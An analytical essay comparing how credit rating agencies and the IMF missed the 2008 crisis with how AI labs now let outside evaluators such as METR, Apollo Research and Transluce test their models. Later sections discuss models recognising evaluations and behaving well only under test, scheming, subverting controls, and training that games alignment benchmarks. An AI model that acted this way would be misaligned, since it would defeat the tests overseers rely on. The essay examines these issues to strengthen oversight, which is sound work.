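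S&P also assumed too little correlation. Richard Gugliada, who had run its CDO group, told the Senate subcommittee that S&P had set the correlation for mortgage securities at 40 out of 100, slightly above the 30 it used for corporate bonds. He thought the crisis showed it should have been 80 or 90. In the two-loan example, moving from 0.4 to 0.8 or 0.9 nearly doubles the risk of the senior tranche. A later version of the model mistakenly treated two companies in the same region as uncorrelated if they were in the same local industry, but as slightly correlated if they were in different ones. S&P staff already knew about this mistake when an outsider pointed it out in 2006, and they had decided not to fix it until the next update.

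The lack of data is a weaker excuse than it seems. Gerardi and colleagues tested what an analyst at the start of 2005 could have predicted with the records available then and knowledge of the future path of house prices. For subprime buyers in Massachusetts, a model based on data from 2000–04, when prices rose quickly throughout, still predicted about 85 percent of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among 2004 buyers and 63 percent of those among 2005 buyers.

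The same exercise exposed a flaw in the industry's usual data, which tracked loans rather than homeowners. If a borrower refinanced twice and then defaulted, the loan records would show two successes and one failure, while the property records would show one family that lost its home. Massachusetts property records also went back to a local housing crash around 1990 and were available, but Gerardi and colleagues found no sign that the industry made much use of them.

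The agencies also put little effort into improving their models. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006, while its revenue soared. S&P bought records of 2.9 million loans in 2005. But Frank Raiter, who ran its mortgage ratings until that year, said management would not pay for the staff to analyse them because S&P already rated about 92 percent of the market, so a better model would have brought in no more money.

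### Ratings paid for by the seller

Under the issuer-pays arrangement, the seller of a security pays the agency that rates it. According to a subcommittee statement, the three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities. In 2006 Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from rating structured products and 32 percent from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds.

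The seller can also approach several agencies and hire the one that offers the best grade. This practice, called rating shopping, inflates ratings even when every agency is honest. For example, three agencies might each make an unbiased guess at how much of a pool deserves AAA, and be equally likely to say 75, 80 or 85 percent. Their guesses would average 80 percent, but if the seller always picked the highest of the three, the share rated AAA would average 83.3 percent. The inflation grows if the agencies then loosen their standards to avoid losing the next deal.

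Witnesses from Moody's and S&P confirmed to the subcommittee that ratings shopping took place. Emails the subcommittee published show the pressure this created. In 2004 S&P staff complained of losing a large deal because they had asked for at least 10 percent more protection against losses than Moody's had. A director in mortgage research at S&P wrote in 2005 that a new model could have come out months earlier "if we didn't have to massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers" to protect market share. (Alt-A loans required little proof of income.) In 2006 a UBS banker warned S&P that its stricter new method would kill its home mortgage business.

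Banks also objected to individual analysts. Richard Michalek of Moody's testified that Credit Suisse First Boston and Merrill Lynch had asked for someone else to handle their deals, and his former manager confirmed it. Michalek had a reputation for making too many comments on the documents.

In spring 2007, S&P analysts rating a CDO called Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 complained that the UBS banker would not cooperate. A senior director saw no reason to tolerate this and said the deals were "likely not to perform". The analysts kept working and found that one tranche narrowly failed their test. They then found a mistake in their calculation, and the tranche passed once they corrected it. S&P gave AAA ratings to three tranches that April. The CDO went into liquidation in 2008, and the AAA securities became worthless.

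Investigators chose these emails from hundreds of thousands of documents, and they show that pressure existed but not how many ratings it changed. Griffin and Tang (2012) got closer to an answer in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* by comparing the size of the AAA tranche in 916 CDOs with the size that a leading agency's own model supported. The agency had often made the tranche larger than the model allowed. The usual reasons for such adjustments did not explain them well, but the CDOs that did worst in the model tended to get the biggest increases. CDOs with bigger increases later suffered worse downgrades.

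That is hard to explain if the agency simply trusted a bad model. If honest analysts were correcting the model's mistakes, their corrections should have made the ratings more accurate.

The payment arrangement alone doesn't easily explain the failure, because issuers had paid for corporate bond ratings for decades without a comparable one. But a typical company sells bonds only occasionally, while a few investment banks brought the agencies one CDO after another and could redesign each to get the grade they wanted. The products were also new, so bad ratings would take years to damage an agency's reputation. In 2005 a committee of central banks at the BIS had concluded that conflicts of interest were no worse for structured products, because agencies would protect their reputations. Issuer-pays was probably most dangerous in combination with weak models, because uncertainty made it easier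 for analysts to justify the grades issuers wanted.

### Honest mistakes

Many of the people closest to these securities believed in them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which assembled CDOs, and AIG, which insured them, lost the most because they had kept the supposedly safest tranches. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". The past record seemed to justify this confidence. S&P had downgraded 0.5 percent of the more than 6,000 mortgage securities it rated AAA between 1978 and 2004.

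Gerardi and colleagues reviewed several bank reports, including Lehman's August 2005 analysis, the one with the "meltdown" path. It set out five paths for house prices and what each would do to a typical pool of that year's subprime loans. The study names the bank only as Bank B, but the scenarios match the Lehman analysis that Bet On It quotes.

| Lehman's scenario | Annual change in house prices | Probability | Losses on the pool |
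|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% | 1–6% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% | 1–6% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% | 50% | 1–6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices did slightly worse than in Lehman's meltdown scenario. In 2008 market prices implied losses of 17 to 22 percent on such mortgage pools, so Lehman's loss estimate was very good. Its analysts did not discuss the scenario in their text, although their tables implied widespread downgrades. Another bank noted in December 2005 that American house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972, and called the risk of a national decline remote.

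The rating agencies misjudged how much damage a fall in house prices would do. In September 2005 S&P published a test in which prices fell by 30 percent over two years for half of a mortgage pool and by 10 percent for the other half. That is a deeper fall than in Lehman's "meltdown" scenario, but S&P predicted losses of only 5.8 percent, about a third of Lehman's figure. It concluded that no investment-grade tranche would default or lose its rating. S&P's estimate for the first three years was about right, but it underestimated the losses that came later.

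S&P and the bank analysts therefore remained confident in subprime securities for different reasons. A reviewer who asked S&P only whether it had considered falling prices would have been reassured. [Stress tests]() can mislead in the same way, because their results depend on the loss model as much as on the scenario.

S&P's mistake could still have been honest, since its data contained no national fall in house prices. But it had reason to look again, because in December 2005 analysts at one of the banks wrote that S&P's loss figure was less than half of theirs for the same scenario. The following May, S&P ran a harsher scenario that included a mild recession, and still expected no downgrades of A-rated securities. Gerardi and colleagues also point out that results depended heavily on how an analyst set up the model, so anyone who preferred low loss estimates could find a defensible way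 to get them.

Some staff at S&P were worried. In a December 2006 email that Coval and colleagues quote, one manager hoped that everyone would be rich and retired "by the time this house of cards falters". Yet in July 2007 the head of S&P's European structured ratings wrote privately that he had never seen a more ethical organisation, and that arrogance was the greater danger. Any large company employs some pessimists, and their emails stand out in hindsight.

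Sincere optimism about house prices explains why banks kept the securities and why investors trusted them, but not why one agency enlarged AAA tranches beyond what its own model supported, or why agencies with record profits spent so little on data. Those choices point to how the agencies earned their money. The ratings meet all three tests for a structural blind spot: the main agencies shared the error, S&P kept to it after outsiders had challenged its numbers, and reviewers can trace it to both tools and incentives. The incentives are much better documented here than for the central banks.

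### What Congress and the SEC changed

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis, passed in July 2010. It required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other measures of risk. American bank regulators did so, but international capital standards, many private investment contracts and state insurance regulators still use ratings.

The law also created an Office of Credit Ratings at the SEC, which inspects each registered agency every year. The law kept an older ban on regulating the substance or methods of ratings, which the Senate subcommittee had listed among the causes of weak oversight. The SEC can therefore check whether an agency follows its own procedures and manages its conflicts of interest, but it cannot order the agency to use a better model.

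Congress also tried to make agencies easier to sue. One provision exposed them to liability as experts if issuers quoted their ratings in official offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote the ratings. SEC rules required some of those documents to disclose ratings, so sales of new asset-backed securities stalled within days, and the SEC suspended the requirement.

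From 2010, the SEC strengthened Rule 17g-5 to curb rating shopping. When a bank hires an agency to rate a structured product, the bank must give the other registered agencies access to the same information, so that they can publish unpaid ratings. Few have done so. An unpaid rating takes as much work as a paid one, and an agency that publishes a harsh rating may annoy a future customer.

Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker made a more radical proposal, under which a board overseen by the SEC, rather than the issuer, would choose the agency to rate each new structured product. The issuer would still have paid, but it could no longer have rewarded a generous agency with more business. The Senate approved the plan in May 2010, but the final law replaced it with a study, which the SEC published in 2012. The SEC never adopted the system, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. It might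 have weakened the incentive to flatter clients, but it could also have guaranteed business to agencies that did poor work.

In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its pre-crisis ratings, and in 2017 Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in a similar case. Neither company admitted breaking the law. Together the settlements came to a little over a third of the three agencies' 2007 revenue.

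### Whether ratings improved

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found no improvement in corporate bond ratings after the law passed. Agencies gave lower ratings, but they issued more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that did not go on to default, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by being stricter with all companies, without getting better at telling safe ones from risky ones. The results are weak evidence about structured products, because they concern corporate bonds, which were never the main problem.

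In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker (2020) studied commercial mortgage securities, a market closer to the original failure. In July 2011 S&P withdrew its rating from a large commercial mortgage deal shortly before the sale closed, because of a problem with its own method. Issuers then largely stopped hiring S&P for such deals. Its later ratings in that market were more generous than its competitors', and it regained business. In January 2015 S&P settled SEC charges over its commercial mortgage ratings and agreed to stay out of part of that market for a year.

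The 2005 BIS committee was optimistic because it expected an agency with a damaged reputation to become more careful. S&P became less careful after the crisis, even under the new oversight, because issuers decided whether it got work. This is only one agency in one market, but it is a direct test of the incentive, and it matters for AI evaluators who depend on developers for money or access.

In 2026 issuers still pay for most ratings, and they still choose which agencies to hire.

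## Who checks AI models, who pays them and who lets them in

AI laboratories also choose the outsiders who assess their products, but some of them refuse payment. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, accepts no compensation for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure model use. A laboratory therefore has no fee to withhold from METR, but it can deny METR access to its models.

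Staff at an AI laboratory compare the results of their own tests with the company's risk thresholds, the levels of ability at which it has promised stronger precautions. The company sets the thresholds, pays the testers, controls what they publish and decides how to respond to a bad result.

Outside evaluators also run tests, and OpenAI has given some of them early versions of its models since GPT-4. Their tests of GPT-5 covered long stretches of independent work, deception of overseers, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory experiments. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, the organization tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026 and compared it with earlier versions.

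Government institutes test models too. In answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British institutes among the testers of its o3 model. Taxpayers fund these institutes, and a laboratory cannot hire a more lenient one, but the institutes also need the laboratory's permission to test a model before its release. OpenAI added that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. That qualification gave the company a good deal of control over what the public read there.

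A bad result from an outside evaluator or an institute does not stop a release by itself, but governments have other powers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

### When a laboratory judges its own threshold

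One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for people to control. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of 2.

Anthropic also wrote a private version, in which it was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that a factor above 2 "seems plausible". METR read the private version and calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

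In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate of 1.97 but left readers unaware of how close that was to the threshold of 2. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell the two apart. METR later estimated a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, for a related measure, the growth of Anthropic's combined benchmark score.

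With a range that wide, whether a company has to act on these numbers depends on where it places the burden of proof. It would have to act if it takes precautions unless it can show that it is below 2, but not if it waits for proof that it is above 2. The New York Fed's staff took the second approach to house prices before the crisis.

Anthropic relies on such estimates partly because its tests have become too easy. On the forum LessWrong, wunan relayed a complaint that, according to one of the company's system cards, all of its tests of AI research ability were close to saturated. A low score on a hard test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a saturated test can no longer provide that evidence.

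The same complaint mentioned a survey in which Anthropic's heaviest AI users reported a median speed-up of 2x, but wunan did not believe this figure because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Overestimating the speed-up would make a laboratory conclude too early that it had crossed the threshold, but a company that wants to avoid new restrictions has a reason to underestimate it.

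### METR inside Anthropic

Evaluators used to see mostly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is not enough, because a model can do serious harm while the company is still using it internally, and because many risks depend on how well the company monitors its models, which testing a model cannot measure. Apollo Research argues that final testing could not have caught a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

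In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that its six members received company equipment and workspace.

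Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. Operational independence is harder for a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its data.

The first large result appeared in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have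 been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3, and that METR guessed AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Anthropic has no veto over METR's publications, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But for this assessment it could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

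Readers therefore know METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the reasoning. This matters more because METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Some of the published figures are also ambiguous. When METR included models from all developers in one calculation, the factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

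A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He pointed out that commercial secrets are a reason not to publish evidence, but don't justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

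Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR from a quarrel with a leading developer.

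### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's promise in September by also promising "employee level" access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

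Each assessor has a different task. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR plans to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models and to look for misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

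Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they work. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that its client might buy is far less independent than an auditor.

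Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides on each request for further access, but Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

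The most serious restriction is that Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one of them. The main argument for working inside a laboratory was that some of the worst risks arise before release, and the public will learn nothing about those risks from this pilot. The full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at the company.

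Apollo Research agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Conversations with employees had become a sensitive subject. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

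The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Either way, the case may affect evaluators, because employees who are unsure what they may share have a good reason to tell evaluators less. Lists of redactions will not include information that employees never volunteered.

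### Auditors before standards

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and several AI companies agreed to in September. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

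An auditor needs a standard to judge a company against. A financial auditor can check whether the accounts follow the accounting rules, but Anthropic wrote in September that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are too vague to verify or disprove, and because researchers have no settled way to measure that risk.

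Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants outsiders to collect and publish much more evidence instead. Scientists elsewhere could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. The redactions at Anthropic show how difficult this will be, because Anthropic most wanted to protect the evidence that would best allow outsiders to judge METR's work.

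### How far the comparison with rating agencies goes

The table sets two of the new arrangements beside those of the rating agencies before the crisis.

| Question | Rating agency in 2006 | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The seller | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | The seller | No fee; Anthropic gives free tokens | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
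| Who controls access? | The seller, who supplies the documents | Anthropic | OpenAI, request by request |
| Who can hold back findings? | The seller, by hiring a different agency | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| What follows from a bad result? | A lower grade, which keeps some investors from buying | METR can publish its disagreement | Transluce can publish it, and a board committee sees the full version |

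The clearest difference is payment, at least for METR and Transluce. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is much closer to the issuer-pays arrangement.

Another difference is that nobody needs an evaluator's approval to sell a model, whereas a bank could lose a sale over one grade in a credit rating. A laboratory can release a model that METR has criticised, so it has less reason to look for a lenient evaluator or fear a harsh one. If governments or customers start to require a clean audit, laboratories will have more reason to shop for one.

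AI laboratories have more power over access than banks had. Of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and METR wrote those 12 in partnership with the developers. It wrote the other three without any company's involvement, and they cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR sometimes tests models independently after release, but it needs permission to study an unreleased model or a company's internal records.

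There seems to be no published evidence that a laboratory has dropped an evaluator for being too strict, or that an evaluator has softened a report to keep its access. This is only mildly reassuring, because the case against the rating agencies rested on subpoenaed emails and on Griffin and Tang's data, and nobody yet has similar emails or data about AI evaluators.

Some of METR's published work is evidence against it softening its reviews. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR updated its review to cover them. It published both versions of the review and explained the differences. METR (2026) had also released two versions of its March review of a report on whether Claude Opus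 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anyone can compare the versions to see what changed after METR talked to the company.

Anthropic also gave METR more access after these criticisms. S&P, by contrast, lost business after it withdrew a commercial mortgage rating in 2011. A laboratory that is falling behind its rivals, or has a more alarming result to hide, may treat its evaluators less well than Anthropic has so far.

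In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges adds that METR would probably fail the independence rules for financial auditors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff.

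The point about authority is stronger, since a bank cannot make its supervisor leave. The personal ties are a conflict of interest, but METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic several times. It can dispute the company's claims but cannot restrict what the company does.

Evaluators therefore share some of the conditions that misled the rating agencies, but nobody has shown that these conditions have led evaluators to a shared error. Without such evidence, it is too early to call the arrangement a structural blind spot.

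### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a mortgage pool, an AI model might behave better because someone is examining it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, has become very common. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December on an alignment evaluation of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

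Suppose that 10 of every 100 models would misbehave in real use, and that a test catches 8 of those 10 if they do not recognise it as a test. In that case, 92 models pass and 2 of them are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10 percent to about 2 percent.

Now suppose that unsafe models recognise the test 96 percent of the time and always behave well when they do. The test then catches about one unsafe model in every 300 models tested, instead of 8 in every 100. Nearly all the unsafe models pass, and a model that has passed still has a 9.7 percent chance of being unsafe. The evaluator therefore learns almost nothing from a pass, although a failure would be as informative as before.

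This is the worst case, because the British figure measures only how often the model suspected a test. A safe model could be just as suspicious, and a suspicious model may behave exactly as it would otherwise. But earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave, so evaluators cannot assume that suspicion makes no difference. Evaluation awareness was also one of METR's main points of disagreement with Anthropic in the March review.

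Running more tests helps less than it might seem. In 100 scenarios, a model with the same rate of suspicion would take about four for ordinary work. Those four are useful only if they resemble the situations people worry about, but they may well be the ones with the least at stake.

Training can also improve a model's test scores without reducing the risk, even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Banks similarly redesigned a CDO until it passed a rating agency's model, which could improve its rating without making it safer.

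Another reason to let evaluators inside AI companies is that records of real work are harder for a model to fake than test results. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use, when they have less reason to suspect a test. That evidence depends on OpenAI's monitors having noticed the attempts, so Apollo Research will also examine whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

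## How the IMF overlooked its own warnings

An evaluator who finds a problem still needs someone to act on it. Before the crisis, IMF economists described many of the weaknesses that later brought down the banks, but until October 2007 the IMF kept telling its member countries that the outlook was good.

One of the IMF's main jobs is to warn its members of economic risks. It regularly monitors countries and the world economy, which it calls "surveillance". IMF economists visit each member country, usually every year, and report on its policies. Twice a year the IMF also publishes the World Economic Outlook, which covers growth, inflation and trade, and the Global Financial Stability Report, which covers banks and markets.

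In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office published a review of the IMF's surveillance in 2004–07. The evaluators read internal and published documents, used surveys, and interviewed IMF staff, Board members, national officials and people at private financial firms. They checked these accounts against each other and dropped any unusual view that they could not support with other evidence. This is good practice, but it favours widely shared opinions, which is a slight drawback in a study of groupthink.

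The evaluators did not fault the IMF for failing to foresee the crisis, its date or its size. They asked whether it had noticed the growing weaknesses in the financial system and warned its members about them. They used hindsight openly because they wanted to draw lessons rather than assign blame.

### Cheerful headlines

In April 2004, IMF staff wrote that the world outlook was "among the rosiest" in a decade. In April 2006, they described an "extraordinary purple patch". In April 2007, with subprime lenders already closing, they forecast that world growth would stay strong and thought the risks had declined since September 2006. In August 2007, the month BNP Paribas suspended its funds, the IMF's management still considered the outlook "very favorable".

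The IMF's tone became more cautious that October, but this did not last. In April 2008 staff estimated that financial firms might lose as much as $1 trillion, and senior officials in some rich countries called this alarmist. By the summer, management was announcing that the United States had avoided a hard landing, but Lehman failed in September.

The IMF endorsed American finance shortly before the crisis. In their 2007 report on the United States, IMF staff wrote that the main banks were sound and that markets "can and do self-correct". They praised the authorities for letting a growing number of financial firms operate without normal supervision. They also recommended the American and British approach to other countries, and noted that Canada's cautious banks earned less on their assets than American ones. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, some of the "impediments" that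 the IMF wanted countries like Canada to remove helped protect them in the crisis. A senior IMF official later admitted that the IMF had missed a warning sign in the high profits of American and British banks.

The assets of Iceland's banks grew from about 100 percent of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent. At that size, a loss of a tenth of their assets would equal almost a whole year's output, which no government could easily cover. IMF staff mentioned the banks' size in their 2007 report but worried more about an overheating economy, and they called Iceland's prospects "enviable". A Board member objected that the country was working like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. Afterwards Iceland went about six months without a mission chief, the economist who leads the IMF's work on a country.

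In August 2008, shortly before Iceland's banks collapsed, the IMF issued two reports on the country. Staff wrote in one that stress tests suggested the banking system was resilient, and in the other that the country could face severe financial strain.

The Global Financial Stability Report also raised risks that the World Economic Outlook and the IMF's public statements left out. In 2005, it said that complacency was the greatest risk in good times and that a shortage of liquidity (ready buyers and lenders) was a major "blind spot". But it did not estimate how much damage these risks could do, and it put them under reassuring headlines. National officials complained of a "laundry list of warnings" with no order of priority, and many admitted that they read only the summaries.

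In a background paper for the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, Angana Banerji found that the IMF's main messages were just as optimistic in confidential discussions as in public. If the IMF had been franker in private, the need to be careful in public might excuse its optimism there, because a warning about a country's banks can start a run on them. Anthropic, by contrast, expressed more doubt in the private version of its August 2026 risk report than in the public one.

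The IMF did forcefully repeat one warning, that foreign lenders might abandon the dollar. Many academic economists raised the same false alarm. IMF staff advised the American government to borrow less so that the country would depend less on foreign money. But in 2006, one of the IMF's departments found that America's trade and income gap with the rest of the world had closely followed household saving and investment, and had little to do with the government's deficit. That finding pointed towards mortgages, but the IMF's advice hardly changed.

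### Rajan's speech

The clearest warning came from the IMF's own chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, who spoke to central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2005. He began his speech, *The Greenspan Era* (2005), by saying that the views were his own. In the paper behind the speech, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), he argued that new kinds of finance could, under some conditions, leave economies more exposed to financial turmoil than before.

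Rajan argued that the way investment managers were paid gave them growing incentives to take risks. Low interest rates strengthened those incentives, so asset prices could move far from what the assets were worth. Meanwhile, credit default swaps were spreading quickly, and firms other than banks managed a growing share of people's savings. If confidence failed in such a system, banks might stop lending to each other, and a full liquidity crisis could follow. Rajan did not predict that mortgages would be the trigger.

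Rajan's audience was not receptive. Kohn (2005), a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued against him in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. He set out what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", which rested on a deep belief in private interest and technological change. Rajan later told Walker in an interview, *Raghuram Rajan — Debt, Monetary Policy, and Unintended Consequences*, that he thought his critics had taken him for an opponent of financial innovation who wanted to return to overregulated banking.

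Rajan's own organisation ignored him, which the hostility at the conference does not explain. The IMF put his speech on its website, and he repeated his argument elsewhere, but it changed neither the IMF's programme of work nor its two main reports. The most common explanation given to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office was that staff thought the danger improbable because they believed financial markets were stable. But Rajan himself had spoken of a "low probability but highly costly downturn". He wanted governments to prepare for it because of the cost, so dismissing it as improbable did not answer his argument.

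Others at the IMF blamed a turf war, in which some staff objected to Rajan taking the lead on financial matters. That could explain why the Global Financial Stability Report ignored him, since another department wrote it. But it is a poor explanation for the World Economic Outlook, which Rajan's own Research Department wrote. The evaluators concluded that it was unclear whose job it was to follow up. Rajan had spoken in a personal capacity, which may have made it easier for everyone to do nothing.

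### An exercise that left out rich countries

After a series of crises in emerging economies such as those of East Asia, the IMF started the Vulnerability Exercise in 2001 to find countries in danger. Staff from several departments looked for weaknesses in each emerging economy's banks, public finances and dealings with the rest of the world, and the results led to stronger warnings.

The exercise did well in the crisis. Using data up to September 2007, staff rated vulnerability as medium or high in every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF support programme. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because such a wide category can include many countries that never get into trouble. Still, the exercise directed attention to the right countries before the worst of the crisis.

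The IMF's vulnerability exercise, which assessed countries' risk of crisis, did not cover rich countries. Some senior staff and Board members had suggested adding them as early as 2003–04, and several rich countries had suffered banking crises not long before. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office could not fully establish why the IMF left them out. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments that their countries were included.

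In 2009 the IMF built a version for rich countries and tested it on data available in 2006. It rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland at high risk of a financial crisis in 2007. The evaluators cautioned that staff had designed this version with hindsight. The proposals from 2003–04 are better evidence of a missed opportunity, because they came before the crisis.

The country reports were similarly inconsistent. Staff warned Ireland about its banks' exposure to an overheated property market but did not discuss the same danger in the United Kingdom, even though one unit covered both countries. They praised Spain for making its banks set money aside during booms but did not suggest that Ireland or the United Kingdom do the same.

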